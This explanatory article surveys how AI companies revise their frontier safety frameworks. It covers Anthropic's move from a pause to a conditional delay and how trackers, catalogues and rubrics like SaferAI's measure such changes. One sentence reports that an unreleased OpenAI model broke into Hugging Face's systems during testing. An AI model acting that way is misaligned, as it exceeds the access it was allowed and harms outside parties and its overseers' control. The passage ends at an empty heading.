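# Published clause-by-clause analyses of frontier AI safety framework revisions

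## Safety frameworks, their versions and who has compared them

A safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy, sets out which capabilities would make an AI developer's models dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework (PF) that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, AI companies from around the world agreed to write such documents. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies that have done so.

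AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published fifteen versions in total, twelve of them revisions. After the larger revisions, outside readers have argued over whether the commitments became stronger or weaker. Settling that question requires comparing the two versions side by side, because changing a single word can weaken a commitment.

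### What a framework contains

A framework starts from capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold could create unprecedented ones. Both apply in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

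The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI uses automated tests that can keep up with frequent model updates, along with slower "deep dives" by experts.

Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Others, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with weapons, limit what users can get out of the model. Anthropic groups both kinds into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the current edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help someone who has basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

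Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

If a model reaches High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had crossed the cybersecurity threshold.

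Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes one of the original goals as a forcing function. If a company has declared that a capability is unsafe to train without certain protections, it has a strong reason to get them ready in time. The strength of that reason depends on the wording, so analysts study each commitment, meaning a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". They ask whether a revision made a material change, which is one that alters what the commitment requires. Rephrasing a commitment or moving it within the document does not count by itself.

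### The versions so far

The dates below, and the form in which each company explained its revision, come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. Anthropic's online version list (2026) gives the same dates for the RSP up to version 3.3.

| Framework | Version | Date | How the developer accounted for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic RSP | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
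| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Itemised changelog |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Itemised changelog |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Redline |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Narrative post |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redline |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Redline |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redline |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redline |
| OpenAI PF | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Itemised changelog |
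| Google DeepMind FSF | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Narrative post |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Narrative post |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Itemised changelog |

Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. OpenAI has not published a new version of its framework since April 2025, but on 18 August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, and during testing another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin and Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), both date most of the framework to 2023, which is a little surprising given how much OpenAI announced as new in April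 2025. The September decision on Astra was still based on version 2, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

RSP 3.4 likewise appears to be Anthropic's current version, and FSF 3.1 was DeepMind's latest when Zhu's collection closed in September 2026. Anthropic is also preparing a policy on the pace of AI development rather than the release of dangerous models. It has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

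Companies sometimes replace a framework file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements across the industry. Five were by Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, and none of those five altered a commitment. The only material differences were in Meta's framework.

Companion documents also make versions harder to compare. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept its safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it edits on its own schedule. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 Anthropic met a goal on testing its own safeguards, and that it removed the goal from the Roadmap on 19 October. No new RSP version records that edit. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. A promise removed from the main document may still appear in one of these, possibly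 in weaker wording.

### How developers account for their changes

A revision account is the developer's own statement of what changed. Zhu sorts these accounts into four forms.

A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions. It marks a corrected comma the same way as a dropped safeguard, so the reader has to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the framework. Of the twelve developers, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. (Zhu's text gives the total as seven, but the appendix lists eight.) It has not published one for the largest revision, the rewrite that produced version 3.0.

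How much a reader learns from an itemised changelog depends on how finely the company divides the changes. OpenAI's changelog for PF version 2 has twelve numbered entries. Microsoft's for its February 2026 revision has six, one of which reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months, but a reader couldn't tell from the entry alone that the interval had doubled.

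In a narrative account, the company describes the revision in prose, usually in the post that announces it. Anthropic did this for RSP 3.0 and DeepMind for FSF 2.0 and 3.0. Such posts tend to explain the reasons for the changes well. The changelog inside the RSP covers version 3.0 in two sentences, one of which refers readers to the post.

The remaining form is no account at all. Elon Musk's company xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing one.

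Accounts of the same revision do not always match. For RSP 3.1, Anthropic's website describes two clarifications, one to the threshold for automated AI research and one on the company's freedom to pause. The changelog in the policy itself has a further item on how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, the periodic assessments that version 3.0 introduced. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. Under Zhu's rules, personal commentary by staff, such as Karnofsky's long post on version 3.0, is not part of the company's account.

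### What the law requires when a framework changes

Anthropic's promise to record differences in its changelog is voluntary, but since 2025 two legal regimes have imposed duties on framework revision. Zhu sets out these duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. The Act does not define "material modification" and applies the term to the framework as a whole, so a change that is material to one commitment might not count.

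Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months. Each framework update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. Signatories must also give the update to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, within five business days.

Neither the Californian nor the European rule requires a company to list each commitment it changed. A company can satisfy the Californian rule with a few paragraphs of reasons, and a changelog entry as general as Microsoft's could pass as an explanation of "how" under the European one. Zhu argues that companies should also have to list every material change and its direction.

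It is also unclear which document the duties apply to. Anthropic writes in RSP 3.4 that it handles statutory definitions such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. In its Frontier Compliance Framework it promises, in wording close to the Act's, to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the RSP, which is the document most commentators read, and treat the legal duty as applying to the compliance framework instead. The compliance framework has had four versions since December 2025. Its changelog covers all four, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against those texts.

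### Four kinds of outside comparison

No law requires developers to list every change to their safety frameworks, and they provide a complete list only when they publish a redline, so people outside the companies have made their own comparisons. These comparisons differ a good deal in what they can establish.

Logging edits requires the least interpretation of any way to compare versions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that records edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. The Watchtower can show that a passage changed, but it has no fixed measure for judging whether the change leaves the company less bound.

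Other analysts score a framework against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for a good one. The most thorough exercise so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Each score applies to one version. Scoring the next version on the same criteria shows whether the framework improved overall by that standard, but a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another, and the total excludes commitments the rubric doesn't cover. For two companies that revised their frameworks during the study, including DeepMind, Stelling and colleagues also listed what had changed.

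Most of the published argument is commentary on selected clauses. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, discuss six changes between RSP 2.2 and 3.0 and give reasons for concern and reasons to be more positive. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite drew similar pieces, including the AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. (Mowshowitz calls the Beta version 1.0.) Commentary can show how much a change matters, which a log or a score does poorly. Mowshowitz, for instance, concedes that OpenAI's old Low and Medium risk levels may have had no practical function, but argues that they helped people think about how capable a model was. However, commentary covers only the clauses the commentator chose, so readers can't tell from it what else changed.

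Tracing every commitment avoids the omissions of a selective reading. The analyst looks for each of the older version's commitments in the newer version, records what happened to it, and then searches the newer version for commitments that weren't in the older one. Zhu did this for twelve version pairs (a version pair is two consecutive versions of one framework) from seven companies. On the pair where Williams and Freund discuss six changes, Zhu traced 69 commitments and counted 86 material changes, 26 of which were new commitments. The two counts don't conflict, since one of the six headings can cover a dozen altered sentences, but they give some idea of how much a selective reading leaves out.

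Of the four kinds of work, only tracing is exhaustive, and only for the pairs of versions someone has traced. Zhu's twelve traced pairs include five from the three developers covered here: RSP 1.0 to 2.0 and 2.2 to 3.0, PF Beta to 2, and FSF 2.0 to 3.0 and 3.0 to 3.1. Zhu also traced RSP 3.0 to 3.1 as a check on the method. Half of the twelve revisions in the table of versions, including DeepMind's first, still have no full trace. Unlike commentary, tracing has the weakness of counting major and minor changes equally. A longer review interval counts as one change, and so does the loss of a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready.

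| Analyst | Versions compared | Kind of work | Verdict in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Policy documents of many AI companies, continuously | Logging edits | No overall verdict; some edits went unannounced |
| Stelling and colleagues | One version each from twelve companies; changes itemised for two, including DeepMind | Scoring against a rubric | Without changelogs, outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening |
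| AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* | PF Beta to 2 | Selected clauses | Responses to Critical capabilities still unspecified |
| Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* | PF Beta to 2 | Selected clauses | "Several fundamental disagreements" with its thinking |
| Williams and Freund | RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | Selected clauses | Rather negative at first, more positive after closer reading |
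| Zhu | Twelve pairs from seven companies, five of them RSP, PF or FSF | Tracing every commitment | Three quarters of changes to existing commitments weaken, remove or relocate them |

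## Trackers and catalogues: The Midas Project, AI Lab Watch and METR

Before Zhu's tracing study appeared in September 2026, readers could follow the companies' promises through The Midas Project's log of policy edits, AI Lab Watch's page of commitments, or METR's catalogue of what the frameworks have in common. None of the three was meant to measure revision, and some show more of a change than others.

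### The Watchtower

When The Midas Project finds a company backtracking, it documents the gap and then presses for a correction with the help of employees, customers and allied groups. Its Watchtower logs both policy edits and apparent violations of policies that haven't changed. Gallagher's 2026 Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, summarises several entries and sorts them into three kinds of failure: evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them.

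Gallagher counts a company as evading a rule when it finds a reading under which the rule doesn't apply. One of her examples is the dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Another is Google's update on 12 February 2026 to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. DeepMind promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (the document that reports a model's test results). Gallagher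 infers that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along.

Gallagher's example of ignoring the rules is xAI. Its August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK benchmark. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but presumably means dishonesty.) xAI's defence is much like Google's, and another reader could easily have classified the case as evasion.

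Only changing the rules involves revising a framework, and the example is Anthropic. Gallagher considers this her most important case because current law cannot deal with it. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but a developer can loosen the framework first and then comply with the weaker version. She would like someone other than the companies to write the minimum standards, as an independent board does for American accounting. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define good ones.

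A rule can move from one of these categories to another. On Gallagher's reading, xAI ignored the MASK threshold in August 2025. Zhu records that in June 2026 xAI replaced the threshold with a general statement about judging whether each risk is acceptable.

### A logged change in full

Two of the Watchtower entries Gallagher summarises are about Anthropic. According to her summary of one, Anthropic released RSP 3.0 in February 2026 and dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Zhu provides more detail by reprinting the passages from both versions.

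| | RSP 2.2 | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When the commitment applies | A model in pretraining is at least as capable as one that requires the ASL-3 Security Standard | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one |
| What Anthropic will do | Pause training | Delay development and deployment as needed |
| When it can proceed | The standard is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient for the model | Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |

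Anthropic explained this change in its announcement, saying the new policy aimed at "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". Zhu therefore codes the change as announced, and as a weakening rather than a removal because version 3.0 still has a passage about delaying development. Gallagher writes that Anthropic dropped the commitment. Both seem to me fair summaries of the texts.

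Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do with a promise to delay while it is well ahead of them. The log entry's summary omits this condition, which determines how often the new promise could apply.

The other entry concerns the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the framework evolved from practices the company has followed for years and explains how it assesses and mitigates threats, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can explain its approach to safeguards without binding itself to particular ones.

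### What a log offers and what it lacks

Zhu treats the Watchtower as the closest earlier work and criticises it because it does not define a measure, report reliability or test for asymmetry.

Without a measure, nobody can turn the entries into a rate. Five logged weakenings mean one thing if a company changed six commitments and another if it changed eighty. Reliability is the degree to which a second reader, given the same passages, would assign the same labels, and the overlap between Google's case and xAI's suggests that Gallagher's headings might not do well on such a test. Asymmetry is the question of whether companies disclose weakenings less often than strengthenings. To answer it, someone has to collect the strengthenings too, and none of Gallagher's headings would suit a revision like DeepMind's version 3.1, in which Zhu counts ten strengthened commitments and six weakened ones.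 (Zhu's own reliability checks have a limitation of their own, since all the second readers were language models.)

Logs have the advantage of being kept as revisions happen. Zhu's study came out seven months after RSP 3.0 and almost two years after the earliest revision it traces, and by then some of the evidence had disappeared. Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve the three versions of the compliance framework that Anthropic had withdrawn. The latest events Gallagher mentions are from 20 March 2026, so she was probably describing one of those three versions. If so, the Watchtower has one of the few outside descriptions of it.

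Speed matters most when a company replaces a file under the same version number, because later researchers must rely on the Internet Archive having captured both copies. Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework this way on 28 March 2025, less than two months after publishing it. The replacement narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models to those that exceed them. It also changed the trigger for withholding a model from a catastrophic outcome to a "threat scenario". People citing version 1.1 could therefore be referring to different rules. xAI replaced a file after two days in August 2025, but the only change was the deletion of one organisation from a list, which Zhu judged immaterial.

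Someone keeping a log can also question the company while an issue is current. Google gave its two answers about Deep Think because The Midas Project asked for them. Zhu used such trackers to identify possible framework versions, but never accepted a tracker as the only evidence that a version existed.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project's other tracker covers a promise that sixteen companies made to governments at the Seoul summit. Their frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project assesses each company on five components of the promise and assigns a letter grade.

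On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It found risk thresholds vague and incomplete throughout, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

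A letter grade is a poor record of revisions. xAI published a second draft of its framework the day after that announcement, and Zhu finds one material change between the drafts, which weakened the framework. A change that small would be unlikely to alter a grade, and a grade given to the first draft would have been out of date within a day. Zhu therefore asks anyone who scores frameworks to name the version they scored and to score again when the company revises it.

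*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a clause on revision that predates the legal duties in California and the European Union. The companies accept that their approaches may change, and say they will then "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". xAI's four revisions without any published account are hard to reconcile with that commitment.

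### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* he describes it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He had collected actions that AI companies should take to improve safety, and he scored several companies on them. On 31 May he announced a page listing the commitments that companies had made on AI safety and extreme risks. The page is not connected to the scorecard, so making or withdrawing a commitment does not by itself change a company's score.

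Most of the announcement is an essay on why companies should make commitments in public. Stein-Perlman argues that a company that has identified a good practice should adopt it, announce it and show that it is following through. He says publicity makes the company more likely to keep its word, earns it credit and encourages other companies to do the same. He also wants companies to separate their plans from their binding commitments, since a stated plan is useful but doesn't oblige the company to follow it.

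He anticipates the objection that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and replies that a company can make a promise conditional on warning signs without settling that disagreement first. When a measure would be costly and ineffective for one company acting alone, he suggests that the company promise to adopt the measure if assured that all the other frontier developers will too, and explain what would count as assurance.

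Conditional promises of this kind make revisions harder to label. If a company had promised to do something regardless of its rivals and then made the promise depend on what they do, the change would be a weakening under Zhu's rules, because the commitment would apply in fewer circumstances. By Stein-Perlman's reasoning, the conditional promise could still be more sensible if acting alone would achieve little. A list of current commitments records only what the company now promises, so readers have to judge the change themselves.

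AI Lab Watch gives its verdicts on revisions in prose and does not appear to have ever used a fixed set of labels. The subtitle of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, for example, calls the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". This compares the new version with both its predecessor and what the situation requires, while a label such as "strengthened" would keep only the first comparison.

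The site was still publishing when OpenAI made that revision in April 2025. Stein-Perlman had said he intended to keep the commitments page up to date, but it is unclear how long he did. Anthropic alone has revised its policy six times since April 2025, so the page is more reliable as evidence of what companies promised in 2024 and early 2025 than of what they promise now.

### METR's catalogue

METR documents safety frameworks without ranking them. Its index of published policies records when each was published and last updated, and lists companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have not published a policy. The index shows that a policy has changed, but readers have to open the documents to find out how.

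METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the more detailed record. It identifies nine components, counts how many of the twelve policies include each one, and illustrates them with excerpts. METR first published this catalogue in August 2024 and updated it in November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. The December edition was still the latest in November 2026.

| Component | What METR looks for | Policies with it |
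|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if safeguards aren't ready | 9 |
| Halting development | A commitment to stop developing if safeguards aren't ready | 8 |
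| Capability elicitation | Evaluations that don't underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | Timelines for when and how often to evaluate | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating the policy | An intention to update, with a procedure | 12 |

METR records only whether each element is present, and it examines one version of each policy at a time. It warns that the policies differ substantially. NVIDIA's and Cohere's, for example, emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. The December edition also quotes legal texts alongside the companies' policies. One of these, the European Code of Practice, requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Readers can compare the companies' thresholds with this requirement, but METR does not say which companies meet it.

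Such a catalogue can miss a revision to a commitment, as METR's accountability component shows. In the March edition, METR (2025) defined accountability as intentions to set up internal and external oversight that would encourage adequate execution of the policy, and the December edition keeps that definition. OpenAI and DeepMind both rewrote their frameworks between the two editions. DeepMind replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function". OpenAI's Beta version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Zhu counts both changes as weakenings. METR's December table lists both companies as having the accountability component, as it would have without these changes.

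A reader with both editions can still learn something from them. The tables would reveal a component that had disappeared from a policy altogether. The excerpts could reveal a subtler change, provided METR had quoted the affected passage both times. The December edition also names the versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind policies it used, so a reader can tell which text an excerpt comes from. (Its editing is less careful elsewhere. The summary still refers to "all three policies", presumably a remnant of the first edition.)

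Two of those versions are now out of date. METR lists Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development based on RSP 2.2, which still had the unconditional pause. Version 3.0 keeps a promise to delay development in some circumstances, which METR could reasonably count as a condition for halting. If it does, its next edition will show no change on this point, although Gallagher reports that Anthropic dropped the commitment and Zhu reports that Anthropic weakened it.

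## Scoring successive versions against a fixed rubric

METR records whether a policy has a component, so a company can empty a commitment of most of its force before METR's table changes. Graders who use a rubric also judge how good each component is. If they score the old version and the new one on the same criteria, the difference between the scores measures the revision. With a weight w for each criterion and a score s on it, the sum is:

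change in total = w₁ × (new s₁ − old s₁) + w₂ × (new s₂ − old s₂) + …

Scoring two versions of a framework against the same rubric shows how good each version is as well as how much the framework changed. A reader can see that a framework has improved but is still poor, which was AI Lab Watch's view of OpenAI's. Weighting the criteria lets graders treat the loss of a safeguard as more serious than a longer review interval. Of the published rubrics, the one from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, comes closest to allowing this kind of comparison.

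### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in October 2025, using criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A 2026 revision changed "Companies" to "Providers" in the title.

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

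- Risk identification is about how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model is close to the limit.
- Risk treatment is about the safeguards and the evidence that they work.
- Risk governance is about who decides, who can object and who checks.

Each dimension divides into groups of criteria, some of which divide again, and weights are assigned at every level. A criterion's share of the total is the product of its own weight and the weights of the levels above it.

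Graders give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the practice, 50% means it gives adequate information but leaves important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Of the 780 scores given to twelve companies on 65 criteria, only one is 100%. Anthropic received it for specifying how often it will repeat its evaluations.

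In the first edition, one researcher graded the first three dimensions and a second graded governance. Two others then checked the scores for consistency, and the team adjusted them until little disagreement remained. The team publishes its reasons for each score and the passages it relied on, so readers can trace a score to its source. It also discloses that SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

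In the revised edition, total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%, so much of the shortfall from 100% reflects practices that no AI company has adopted. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% for stating their acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity.

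Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks themselves. They excluded model cards and research papers because large companies publish more of them, and because describing a safeguard in a model card does not commit a company to using it again. As a result, a company that moves a commitment from its framework to a companion document, as Anthropic did with its safety goals in 2026, can score lower on the new version even if the commitment is intact.

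### One clause in xAI's framework

Two of the companies, xAI and DeepMind, published new versions while the study was under way. Stelling and colleagues scored the newer versions and made a table for each company showing the old wording, the new wording and the score each change affected.

One change in xAI's table concerns what the company will do if it learns of an imminent and seriously harmful event. In its February 2025 draft, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". In August, it changed this to "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify and cooperate with" those agencies. The revision made both notification and cooperation optional and dropped the word "immediately".

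The change affected the criterion on escalation procedures, which covers what a company does when an incident occurs. The graders scored the August version at 50% and cited "may" and "if we determine it is warranted" as the weaknesses. They record that the revision lowered this score, but they do not appear to have published the score the February draft would have received.

The only scores above 50% on the scale are 75, 90 and 100%, so the new wording lowered xAI's score for escalation by 25 to 50 percentage points. Escalation makes up a quarter of the decision-making group, which is a quarter of governance, which is a quarter of the total, so it is worth 1.56% of the total. On this criterion alone, the new wording therefore lowered xAI's total by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a percentage point. xAI's total is 16%. Because the published totals are whole percentages, someone comparing only the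 totals before and after the revision might have seen no change.

The graders cited the same clause under two other criteria:

| Criterion | xAI's August score | Share of the total | Effect of one 25-point step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 50% | 1.56% | 0.39 points |
| Sharing evaluation results with relevant stakeholders | 25% | 1.06% | 0.27 points |
| Sharing information with industry peers and government | 25% | 0.42% | 0.10 points |

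If the February draft had been one step higher on all three, the whole change would have been worth about three quarters of a point. The graders were also not entirely consistent about the clause. Its "may" counted against xAI on escalation, but under the last criterion they gave xAI extra credit for a "clear commitment to potentially share information with law enforcement".

The table of changes is more useful than the totals for judging a revision, because a reader can compare the wordings and disagree with the graders. The table needs careful reading, though. For example, a row about external auditors carries the number of the internal-audit criterion. The study also records losses better than gains. Its company summaries for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind list "Changes that lowered their scores" since each company's first version, but they have no matching lists of changes that raised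 scores, so a reader can't work out the net effect.

### What the weights do to a change

SaferAI's criterion on halting development makes up 3.25% of the total score. Anthropic scored 50% on it for RSP 2.2, which still had the unconditional pause. Stelling and colleagues describe version 3.0 in a footnote as a move away from unilateral pause commitments, but they did not rescore Anthropic. A zero for version 3.0 on this criterion would have lowered Anthropic's total by 1.6 points. The actual drop would probably be smaller, since version 3.0 keeps a conditional promise to delay.

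Anthropic could recover those points fairly easily. Another criterion, worth 5%, covers whether a company justifies leaving certain risks out of its framework, and Anthropic scored 25% on it. If it explained its omissions well enough to score 75%, it would gain 2.5 points, so a framework with no pause commitment but better reasons for its omissions would score higher than RSP 2.2.

Anyone who regards the pause as the main point of the RSP will find that result absurd, while someone who never believed that a company would pause alone may think the weights about right. The total can't settle this dispute because the weights reflect the authors' own judgement of what matters. But the authors publish every weight and score, so a critic can recalculate the total with different weights.

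Some changes don't affect the total because of how the scores combine. A company can earn marks for deployment safeguards either through its own measures and the proof that they work, or through strong outside verification. The graders take the higher score. OpenAI has 40% by the first route and 25% by the second, so it could delete every promise of outside verification for these safeguards and keep its 40%.

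Other changes fall outside the rubric. None of the 65 criteria covers which of a company's models the framework applies to, so when Meta narrowed its framework's scope in March 2025, the change would not have lowered its SaferAI score.

### The same text, graded twice

OpenAI did not publish a new version of its Preparedness Framework between the two editions of SaferAI's study. Its scores changed on four criteria all the same:

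| Criterion | OpenAI, first edition | OpenAI, revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to halt development | 25% | 50% |
| Culture of speaking up | 10% | 25% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 50% | 25% |
| External auditors | 75% | 50% |

The total stayed at 33%, because the two rises and the two falls roughly cancelled out.

The graders presumably reread the framework and changed their minds about some grades, and the second set may well be more accurate. But a 25-point shift is as large as the smallest drop xAI's new wording could have caused on escalation. If one team had graded PF version 2 in 2025 and another had graded an identical text in 2026, a reader comparing the scores would have concluded that OpenAI had strengthened its pause policy and weakened its incident response.

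Total scores are steadier than scores on single criteria because errors in different directions offset each other, but they also make a real change hardest to see. It is safest for the same people to grade both versions at the same time, with the texts side by side. SaferAI's tables of changes for xAI and DeepMind come close to this but don't include scores for the older versions.

### GovAI's seven criteria

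*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a much coarser rubric of seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide graders. All three were at GovAI, where Williams and Freund later published their commentary on RSP 3.0.

| Category | Criterion | What graders judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptable |
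| | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have the resources and independence they need |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
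| | External scrutiny | Whether third parties review the framework and audit its use |

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of grading. Independent experts, ideally more than twenty, could fill in a survey. Experts could instead take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade, read each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then grade again. Or auditors could grade the framework with access to staff and confidential documents.

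The paper uses its rubric to grade five hypothetical frameworks. In their review of earlier work, Stelling and colleagues note that it did not grade any real ones. It is unclear whether anyone has since used the rubric on two versions of the same framework.

Grading each criterion separately would suit some revisions well. For RSP 3.0, graders could raise Anthropic's grade for feasibility and lower its grade for credibility. Two grades would describe the dispute over the pause commitment better than one number, because both sides can agree that the new promise is easier to keep and still disagree about whether that justified the loss of credibility.

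Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade for a similar reason. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not, in their view, deserve praise. For anyone who wants a total anyway, they suggest multiplying the three categories together, so that good governance can't make up for a framework that wouldn't work. In SaferAI's weighted sum it partly can. (The formula also includes a weight for each category, but in a product the weights multiply out to a constant and change nothing about how frameworks compare.)

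Letter grades are too coarse to capture small revisions. The authors concede that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, especially in the middle of the scale. xAI's change from "would" to "may" would probably not change any of the seven grades. One of the 21 indicators, under robustness, is whether the company keeps reviewing and updating its framework. The authors mean updates that incorporate new research and lessons from experience, but a grader who read the indicator loosely could give a company credit for revising often, whether the revisions strengthened or weakened the framework.

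### The Future of Life Institute's verdict on pause pledges

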